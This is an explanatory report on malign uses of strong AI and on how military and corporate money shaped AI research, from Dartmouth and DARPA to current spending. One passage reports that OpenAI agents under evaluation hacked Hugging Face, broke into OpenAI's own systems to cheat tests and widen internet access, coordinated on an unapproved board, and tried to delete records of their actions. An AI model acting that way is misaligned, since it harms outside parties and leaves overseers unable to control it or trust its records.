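# Malign Uses of Strong AI and the Role of Military and Corporate Funding

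## What do strong AI, malign use and military-industrial entanglement mean?

Malign use of strong AI is the deliberate use of highly capable artificial intelligence to do serious harm or to gain illegitimate power. Many people who worry about AI fear that it will escape human control, while others worry more about AI under the control of a terrorist, an army or a would-be dictator. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that intentionally malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety, and connected it with military funding. Most safety research at the time dealt with badly designed systems.

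### Two meanings of strong AI

The older meaning of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) contrasted it with "weak AI", the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle rejected this claim and offered a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the person lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of person and rulebook understands. Searle answered that the person could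 memorise the rulebook and would still not understand Chinese.

Whoever is right about the Chinese room, the argument has little bearing on how dangerous a machine is, because it assumes that the room gives correct answers. If a machine can plan a bombing campaign well, it is no safer because it doesn't understand what a bomb is.

The newer meaning of "strong AI" concerns ability. It refers to a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and this report uses the term only in that sense from here on. Most people now call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland was already using that phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which he warned that fully automated arms production would push evenly matched rivals into a headlong military build-up. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial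 Intelligence*, written for the US Marine Corps University Press, uses "strong AI" and "AGI" interchangeably but sets the bar far above human level.

Definitions of AGI differ on how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI uses a commercial definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft also signed an agreement that tied AGI to at least $100 billion in profits. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates breadth from level of ability, both of which strong AI needs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one thing, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

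By December 2026 the best models are close to this mark, and people disagree about whether they have reached it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks at a computer. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

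The dispute is partly about definitions. The heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and their suppliers have an interest in the outcome. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI was here. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

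### Malign use, misalignment and accident

Malign use is the use of a working AI system by a person or organisation that intends to cause serious harm or gain illegitimate power. The harm comes from the system doing what its user wants. Risk analysts similarly distinguish a hazard, which is any source of danger, from a threat, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the amount an AI system adds to a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Developers try to limit uplift by training models to decline harmful requests, which is known as refusal.

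A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. An accident results from a fault or a misunderstanding rather than from such an aim. Yampolskiy classified all these possibilities by what made the system dangerous and whether that happened before or after its makers deployed it. The examples below are his, somewhat condensed.

| Cause of the danger | Before deployment | After deployment |
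|---|---|---|
| People, on purpose | An army builds robot soldiers; an insider sabotages the code | A user orders a crime; a hacker reverses the system's goal, so that it maximises cancer cases |
| People, by mistake | Programmers leave bugs or specify goals that fit human values badly | The system mishears a command, or carries out a foolish one |
| Environment | A complete system arrives from an unknown source, such as an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
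| The system itself | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system that passed every test turns on its makers |

Malign use belongs to the "on purpose" row, which also covers systems built to be malevolent from the start. Misalignment can come from a mistake or from the system modifying itself. Some of the entries are far-fetched, and Yampolskiy did not estimate how often any of them would occur. He also conceded that a real system may pick up problems at both stages. The table is still useful because the rows call for different remedies. Better training can reduce mistakes, but it does nothing about a hostile owner, who would benefit from a more reliable system.

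The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, is a clear case of serious harm without malign use. While OpenAI was evaluating its own models, some of them hacked into the repository. They were running as agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's first account, which called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

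A month later, the AI research institute METR published an independent investigation. It found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. Before the attack, agents had also hacked OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests or gain wider internet access, and some had tried to delete or alter the records of their actions. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions that "no human directed".

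If a criminal gang had pointed the same agents at the same target, the case would have been malign use, though the damage might have looked the same. In Yampolskiy's scheme, the real event fits best under mistakes, since neither account describes agents that rewrote themselves. This does not clear OpenAI of responsibility, because the company chose to run the tests and, in its own statement, presented the incident as evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards".

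### Why the border is in dispute

Intent to cause serious harm is a good test of whether a gang's use of AI is malign, but it works poorly for an army, because soldiers intend serious harm and weapons are made to cause it. Whether a military use is malign therefore depends on whether the harm is justified, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that. Suppose an air force uses a model to choose targets. One engineer sees a democracy defending itself within the laws of war, perhaps killing fewer civilians than it would if a tired human analyst chose the targets. Another sees an unjust war that has become easier to fight.

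Using legality as the test narrows the disagreement over what counts as malign use but does not end it, because governments write many of the laws that bind them and can lawfully do things that many of their citizens regard as abuse. This is why "any lawful use" contract clauses are disputed. They let a government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own limits.

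Yampolskiy saw that whether an AI is called malevolent depends partly on who is judging it. If the Islamic State built an AI that enforced its religious law exactly as designed, the West would call it malevolent. The Islamic State would think the same of a Western system that enforced liberal democracy. He concluded that telling a malevolent AI from a slightly better weapon was an important problem for safety research, but he did not solve it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would settle part of this problem by banning all weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. They object to the machine's role in the decision to kill, even when the cause is just.

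It seems fairest to call a use plainly malign only if almost no one except the perpetrators would defend it, as with the mass murder of civilians or a coup against an elected government. If a military use is lawful but some people condemn it, it is better to call it contested and give the reasons on each side.

### What counts as a threat to humanity

The phrase "threat to humanity" can mean extinction. It can also mean the deaths of perhaps hundreds of millions of people, with survivors who rebuild. Or it can mean that people survive but permanently lose the power to govern themselves, either to a small ruling group or to machines they have come to depend on.

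Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "existential risk" for anything that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, and so does a lasting loss of self-government. Mass death does so only if civilisation never recovers. Their reason for giving permanence so much weight appears in a formula adapted from the study of industrial hazards:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

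Hazard stands for how severe and common the source of danger is, exposure for how much people come into contact with it, and vulnerability for how easily it damages them. If nobody can recover from the event, the ability to cope falls to zero and the risk grows without limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the basic equation notional, and the infinite risk is best not taken literally, because then even the smallest chance of extinction would outweigh every other concern. The sensible point behind it is that nobody could learn from such a disaster and do better next time.

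Claims about these outcomes also need different evidence. Existing weapons could already kill hundreds of millions of people. Killing everyone is much harder, because the attack must also reach people on remote islands and in submarines and bunkers. A permanent tyranny might kill relatively few people, but it would have to outlast its founders and survive every later revolt. Evidence that AI makes mass killing easier therefore does not show that it could cause human extinction.

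### Dual use and Eisenhower's two warnings

Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to machine learning for drug discovery, which has also advanced the design of chemical weapons. Some scholars want a firmer separation between civilian and military uses. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes, among other alternatives, an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. Max (2025) objects in *High vs. Low AGI* that the idea of dual use hides how differently companies and states build their systems, and would classify commercial and security systems separately. Either scheme will be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same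 model can draft a sales letter and a battle plan.

In his televised farewell address of 17 January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the "military-industrial complex", the armed forces together with the arms makers, might gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", over government. He used an old image of dual use to explain how the complex arose. Before the Second World War, he said, the United States had no arms industry, because makers of ploughshares could make swords when needed. The Cold War had required a permanent arms industry, and Eisenhower accepted the need for it. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment and that annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations.

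The second warning is less famous and closer to the history of AI. Eisenhower said research had become so costly that "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity", and that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also feared the opposite, that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. That same night, Eaton (1961), in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, combined these warnings into a single "military-scientific industrial elite", which blurs who was supposed to be controlling whom. The editorial introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)* on the website Teaching American History acknowledges that his own nuclear weapons policy had helped the military-industrial complex grow.

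Military-industrial entanglement is the mutual dependence of armed forces, companies and researchers through money, contracts, staff and shared goals. The term is somewhat wider than Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" because the largest AI companies are not mainly arms makers.

### Three claims that can come apart

Critics of this entanglement usually make three claims together. The first is that military and corporate money shaped AI, particularly money from DARPA, the advanced research agency that the US Department of Defense founded in 1958. (The department, or Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The second is that malign use of strong AI could threaten humanity. The third is that responsibility also falls on the technical community, meaning the researchers and engineers who build AI, together with their universities, professional societies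 and conferences.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The military may have funded decades of research and received little more than better logistics. A fanatic with a capable model is just as dangerous if a charity funded its training. Engineers may share the blame for a single unlawful killing that puts nobody else at risk. They may also be blameless for a catastrophe, if the replaceability argument is sound and refusing would have changed nothing because someone else would have done the work.

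Yampolskiy wrote that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, and that it was therefore no surprise that the main machines built to be dangerous were robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. He gave no figures for the claim about funding.

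## Who paid for the development of AI?

Yampolskiy's claim that militaries funded most AI researchers fits American universities fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s. It does not fit the field's founding workshop, which a charity and a few companies paid for, or the present, when four technology companies together invest far more than any government research agency. The fullest account of the early decades is the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Its chapter on AI relies mostly on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres. Many of those centres had depended on federal grants, which is a reason to trust the chapter's praise of federal funding slightly less.

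### Small sums in the 1950s

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which is usually considered the start of the field. Researchers from industry received their normal salaries from their employers. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM signed the proposal with two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. The National Research Council judges that the foundation would have given McCarthy much less attention without Shannon's reputation. IBM might have become the field's patron, but it lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI.

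The armed services were already paying for much of the research itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist at Dartmouth. This program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and many people regard it as the first successful AI program. The Air Force covered almost the whole cost through RAND, the think tank it had set up after the Second World War, and had also paid for the computer. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded most of Newell and Simon's later work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s. The Navy also funded the university laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, the best known of the early neural networks.

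McCarthy and Minsky started their Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to help supervise the laboratory's six mathematics students.

Military funding did not make AI unusual. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by a historian of computing in Communications of the ACM, military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. In that decade IBM earned more from custom military systems, such as hardware for the SAGE air defence network, than from its new lines of standard computers. Spending on AI was tiny compared with spending on SAGE or the guidance systems for Minuteman missiles. The historian sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers"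 who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

This is a good answer to the view that AI is a distinctively military science, but a weaker answer to the claim that military money shaped AI. If the Pentagon paid for most of American computing, it may have shaped all of it, including AI. AI also stayed dependent on the Pentagon long after the 1950s, as the budget figures for the 1980s show.

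### ARPA and its favoured universities

In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Until then AI had consisted of a few small projects. Licklider argued that AI was central to the agency's mission because armies would need it for advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and direct their forces. He interpreted command and control very broadly, and paid for work on language, theorem proving, pattern recognition and graphics.

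The best-documented grant went to Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, a little under $800,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there. In 1965, ARPA increased Stanford's allocation enough to pay for better computers and five major team projects. Carnegie started early in AI, but its ARPA funding grew more slowly. It had won substantial money from the agency by the 1970s, according to Communications of the ACM.

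ARPA also paid for AI at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which set up a centre in 1966 to develop machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". The centre built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. A second tier of about nine other universities received less money.

The agency gave this money largely on trust. It held no formal competitions and did not ask the favoured groups to commit to specific products. Licklider had taught at MIT before he funded it, and he later returned to run Project MAC. Such an arrangement would look improper today, but it let researchers spend years on problems with no obvious use. Newell said support on this scale had been beyond his group's "wildest imaginings".

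Early AI researchers had few alternatives to military funding. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, while the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, made few grants for computing research before the 1970s. AI research required large, expensive computers and produced almost nothing that could be sold.

### The Mansfield Amendment

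On 19 November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of a defence authorisation act. It limited the Pentagon's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions. The Vietnam War was under way, and the public was increasingly concerned about the military-industrial complex and the military's dominance of academic science.

The Pentagon kept funding AI after the amendment, which was meant to loosen the military's hold on universities. The government moved some basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation, but according to the National Research Council, ARPA's funding for the leading AI laboratories at Carnegie Mellon (Carnegie's new name), MIT and Stanford hardly diminished. However, ARPA now had to look for military uses for the work it funded. Lawrence Roberts, who became head of its computing office in 1969, gave AI its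 own budget line, which made it easier for Congress and the Pentagon to examine. His office also asked for more interim reports and more tangible results.

Historians date this change differently. Communications of the ACM dates the decisive law to 1973 and connects it with the addition of "Defense" to the agency's name, which changed from ARPA to DARPA. In the same year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for a British research council. The Pentagon then convened its own panel, and DARPA moved money away from robotics, which hurt SRI badly. People who lived through the period disagree about how much Lighthill's report influenced these events. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office in the 1980s, maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

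The field as a whole kept growing. Membership of the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Much of this growth was outside the few laboratories that DARPA had made famous, so histories written by the leaders of those laboratories probably exaggerate both the agency's importance and the harm its cuts did.

Speech recognition shows how hard it can be to say who paid for a technology. Bell Laboratories had worked on it since the 1950s. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing software that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. A system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA had not settled in advance how to test the results, and it ended the project after a dispute about them. IBM continued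 to fund its own research. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the problem as students at Carnegie Mellon, went to IBM and then founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Dragon received DARPA contracts from 1986 and sold a successful dictation program in 1997. DARPA now lists automated voice recognition among its contributions to civilian life, which is fair as long as IBM and Bell are also credited.

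### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Strategic Computing programme was DARPA's most ambitious attempt to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells its history from interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned the study, argued for months about who would control the findings, and withdrew its support before the work was finished. Roland and Shiman had unusually good access and little reason to flatter the agency.

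The two men who started the programme wanted different things from it. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer research short of money. He imagined a pyramid, with networks and chip-making services at the bottom, then microelectronics, new computer designs and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He expected researchers to discover which uses were possible as the components improved. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the idea to Congress, the White House and the armed services, and he wanted to promise them products. He tied it to President Reagan's military build-up and to fears that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. According to the Good Science Project, Kahn thought Cooper was imposing the style of NASA, which worked towards fixed targets. Kahn gave way, and the military applications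 helped DARPA win a larger computing budget.

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and estimated a five-year total of about $600 million. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over the ten years to 1993. The two totals cover different periods, so the higher figure was not an overrun.

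The plan openly described the military uses of the money, including future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out reconnaissance and attacks. According to the plan, commanders defending against nuclear missiles would have so little time to react that they would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. DARPA first chose one demonstration for each of the main armed services. All the demonstrations relied on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists.

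| Application | Service | What DARPA wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | A driverless vehicle for missions such as reconnaissance | DARPA cancelled it, while Carnegie Mellon's NavLab research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | An assistant for overloaded combat pilots, with speech recognition | It yielded some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
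| Battle management | Navy | A planning aid for an aircraft carrier's battle group | The Navy received two working expert systems for planning and analysis |

The land vehicle in DARPA's plan shows how large a leap the agency expected. The vehicle was to find its own way across up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres per hour. It would work out a route from a digital map, then revise it as cameras picked out obstacles and landmarks. DARPA estimated that navigation would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 per second, while existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 per second. Vision was harder still, requiring between 10 and 100 billion instructions per second when the most powerful conventional computers could perform 30 to 40 million. All this equipment had to weigh no more than a few hundred pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

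Computers became much faster, but researchers never found a vision method that could reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of the scene. They also failed to combine the techniques of expert systems into one general-purpose package that engineers could adapt to any task. Roland and Shiman call vision and expert systems the programme's greatest disappointments, although DARPA had thought them the most promising. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the goals of 1983. Expert systems also did well at planning, which helps explain why the Navy's project succeeded and the Army's did not.

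Some of the best results came from lower down Kahn's pyramid. A DARPA service called MOSIS let university researchers design their own chips and have them manufactured. The programme also supported the Connection Machine, a computer that divided its work among a very large number of processors. The machine worked, but was so hard to program for most purposes that its maker, Thinking Machines, gave up building hardware. Meanwhile, DARPA struggled to run the programme. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. By the end, the programme's leaders had dropped machine intelligence as a goal and renamed the effort "high performance computing".

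At the start, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that the programme would produce autonomous weapons. DARPA had openly stated this ambition in its plan, but the programme did not produce such weapons because the technology fell short.

Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Its tables for basic and applied research, added together, put the Pentagon's share at about 84% in both years, slightly more than the military's share of all federal research money in the 1950s. The Pentagon's share of federal funding for basic AI research fell from 73% to 59%, but it supplied more than 90% of the money for applied work throughout. About 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms.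 The council's tables exclude private investment, which the programme also attracted. Much of that investment went to makers of specialised AI computers, whose market collapsed when cheaper workstations caught up.

### DART, driverless cars and Siri

The usual defence of all this spending is DART, a later addition to Strategic Computing. The US military used this logistics planner to move troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence paraphrased a former head of the agency as saying that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". Roland and Shiman report a more modest claim, that DART repaid the AI spending of the Strategic Computing years.

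The difference is large because the bigger claim also covers the 1960s and 1970s. Neither book shows a calculation, and a researchers' association quoting its members' main funder is not a neutral source. The story is better evidence of what the agency valued. After three decades of work on reasoning, language and vision, its former head chose to boast about a more efficient way of getting an army to a war.

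DARPA later returned to driverless vehicles, offering prizes instead of large contracts. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across roughly 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, but no vehicle got much further than seven miles. It doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles finished the course and Stanford's won. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team won $2 million in a race through mock city streets. The prizes were small compared with the Strategic Computing budget, and the teams got most of the money for their vehicles elsewhere. Google started its own driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired other veterans of the races.

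Siri has a similar history. In 2003 DARPA chose SRI, the institute that had built Shakey, to lead a large project on a software assistant that would learn from its user and help military staff who had too much information to handle. SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007, Apple bought it in 2010, and the assistant appeared on the iPhone in 2011. In both cases the Pentagon paid for the uncertain early research, and consumer companies then hired the people and used their ideas.

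### Japan, Britain and China

Other governments also paid for AI, and not always through their armed forces. Japan's trade ministry ran the Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent more than $400 million over about ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. Roland and Shiman conclude that it strengthened Japanese computing but did not put Japan ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI grew in those years. Britain responded to Japan in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million. Industry was to provide £150 million, and three government bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, paid the rest. China's government now spends far more. Its guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. Private investment in Chinese AI was only $12.4 billion in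 the latest annual count, against $285.9 billion in the United States, so comparing private investment alone greatly understates China's effort.

### How companies overtook the state

After about 2010, the most successful method in AI was training large neural networks, which improved with more data and computing power. Internet companies had plenty of both. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (*Science*, 2023), reports that the share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

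Companies also dominate the newest figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models compiled by Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is incomplete and probably favours large systems that attract attention, but this bias can't explain so wide a gap. Since 2014, Google has released 191 notable models, compared with 26 from Stanford, 25 from Carnegie Mellon and 15 from MIT, the universities that ARPA once built up.

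Computing power is also concentrated among a few companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Large cloud companies are driving the growth by expanding their data centres.

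Doctoral hiring may be shifting back toward academia. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and according to a summary of the same index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), "the new PhDs took jobs in academia, not industry". This probably refers to the additional graduates, not all of them, but it is still a reason not to treat the 70% from 2020 as current.

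Spending in 2026 shows the shift from military to corporate funding. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion this year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the third quarter alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of DARPA's annual budget in less than two days.

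The Pentagon has nevertheless begun to request very large sums of its own. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported the department's first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy, at $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon wants $29.5 billion for supercomputers and secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The largest increase is for an office that tests autonomous systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request for that office at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million.

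| Spender and year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | All capital spending, including some unrelated to AI |
| DARPA, fiscal 2026 | $4.3 billion | The agency's whole budget, in every field |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2026 request | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion is for aerial drones |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2027 request | $29.5 billion | AI supercomputers and data centres |
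| Pentagon, fiscal 2027 request | $54.6 billion | The office for autonomous warfare |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Amazon's investment includes warehouses, and most of the Pentagon's AI and autonomy money for 2026 was for drones and other vehicles. The sums for 2027 are only requests. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes AI infrastructure in $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy. All of that money is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to approve through a separate budget bill.

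No reasonable adjustment, however, would close the spending gap between DARPA and the companies. DARPA once paid for most American AI research, but it could not now afford to build the data centres for a leading model. The Pentagon as a whole has requested $1.45 trillion for 2027, about twice what the four companies are investing this year. It can easily afford to be one of the field's biggest customers, though it can no longer expect to be its main funder.

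## Did the funders change what was built?

Budget figures alone can't show that military or corporate money changed the direction of AI research, because a funder can pay for research without directing it. In the 1960s, ARPA gave its favoured laboratories money largely on trust, and the researchers mostly spent it on what interested them.

Funders could steer research in four ways. They can choose the problems, by offering grants for some topics and ignoring others. They can define success, for instance by demanding a better test score every year. They can supply the staff and computers that some research needs. They can also affect what researchers publish, through secrecy or because few people want to annoy a sponsor. Researchers may not feel any of this as pressure. Someone who works on a well-funded problem with free software may see that problem as the interesting part of the field.

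### What the Pentagon asks for

Agencies issue calls for proposals to describe the research they hope to fund. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants database, dated from late 2007 to late 2023. The Pentagon issued 9,292 of them. The researchers kept only the PDF files, because the rest were mostly budgets, worksheets and templates, and this left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the collection, sort it by topic and find programmes that the Pentagon regularly reissues. They then closely read a selection, including three long-running basic research programmes and a group of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield. Because they did not count how many calls had a given feature, the study gives examples of what the Pentagon wants but does not show how typical they are.

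Widder and colleagues found that funding calls for basic research often named military applications, even though such research is supposed to seek knowledge with no particular application in mind. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "ambitious 'blue sky' research" but required a connection to long-term national security needs. One suggestion was that studies of neural activity could help link "warfighters and future AI agents". An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges requested work on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and mentioned artillery targeting as a possible use. DARPA's calls for applied research were more direct, with one from 2019 seeking technology for "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance".

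It is harder to tell whether this language changes the research. A physicist who adds a paragraph about artillery to a proposal may still do the same physics. Widder and colleagues think the language affects more than the proposal, because applicants learn to see problems as the Pentagon does. But a call for proposals records only what officials hoped to buy, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts awarded would add to theirs.

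They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out that it fails under realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the failure, so each shortcoming justifies the next grant. In a 2011 funding call, officials objected that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of average people. In a 2021 call, officials praised the "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They then questioned whether the method would work on practical problems.

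Civilian science often works like this too. The Pentagon adds a view about which failures matter. In its 2010 Mind's Eye programme, DARPA complained that computer vision relied too much on standard datasets and too little on realistic settings. It wanted a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and learn to notice anything unusual. Priorities changed more clearly in the Vannevar Bush programme, where the aim for brain-machine interfaces went from helping soldiers recover from brain injuries in 2016 to connecting soldiers to AI systems in later years.

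A university can ignore such preferences more easily if it has other sources of money. Carnegie Mellon, one of ARPA's early favourites, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. That figure covers the whole university, so its AI researchers may be more or less dependent than that. The university requires that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, although it allows exceptions. It defines research unrelated to weapons broadly enough to have included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, on the grounds that the university did not itself put weapons on it.

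### Late to deep learning

The same documents are also good evidence that the Pentagon did not direct AI's biggest recent advance. According to Widder and colleagues, the officials who wrote the calls considered deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unsuitable for military problems until about 2020. A 2018 call cited its "crippling fragility" and implied that a method needing so much data was not "physically viable" for controlling military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it.

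The distrust was not universal, since a 2017 call asked for deep learning to analyse networks of connections. But officials generally took up new techniques after academics had made them prominent. In 2013, apparently following academic fashion, they changed "belief formation" in a social science call to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in a kind of statistical model that was popular at the time.

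Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", meaning that each side recruits the other to its own purposes. Academics provide methods and promises, and the Pentagon provides money and problems. This seems a fair description, since the calls show the Pentagon influencing what researchers should use AI for and researchers influencing which kind of AI the Pentagon wanted.

### Computer vision and surveillance

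Patents can help trace research from the grant to its intended uses. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2025, linked more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. All the papers came from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020. The study classed any patent containing at least one word from a list of indicators as a surveillance patent.

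Patents cited 664 of the conference's papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited half of these. For the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 papers, and surveillance patents cited 79% of them. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to more than 1,800. The typical words in paper titles also changed, from words such as "shape" and "edge" in the 1990s to words such as "action" and "person" in the 2010s.

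Six researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents. They found that 90% described technology for extracting data about people, and 68% specifically concerned human bodies or body parts. Only 1% dealt exclusively with things other than people.

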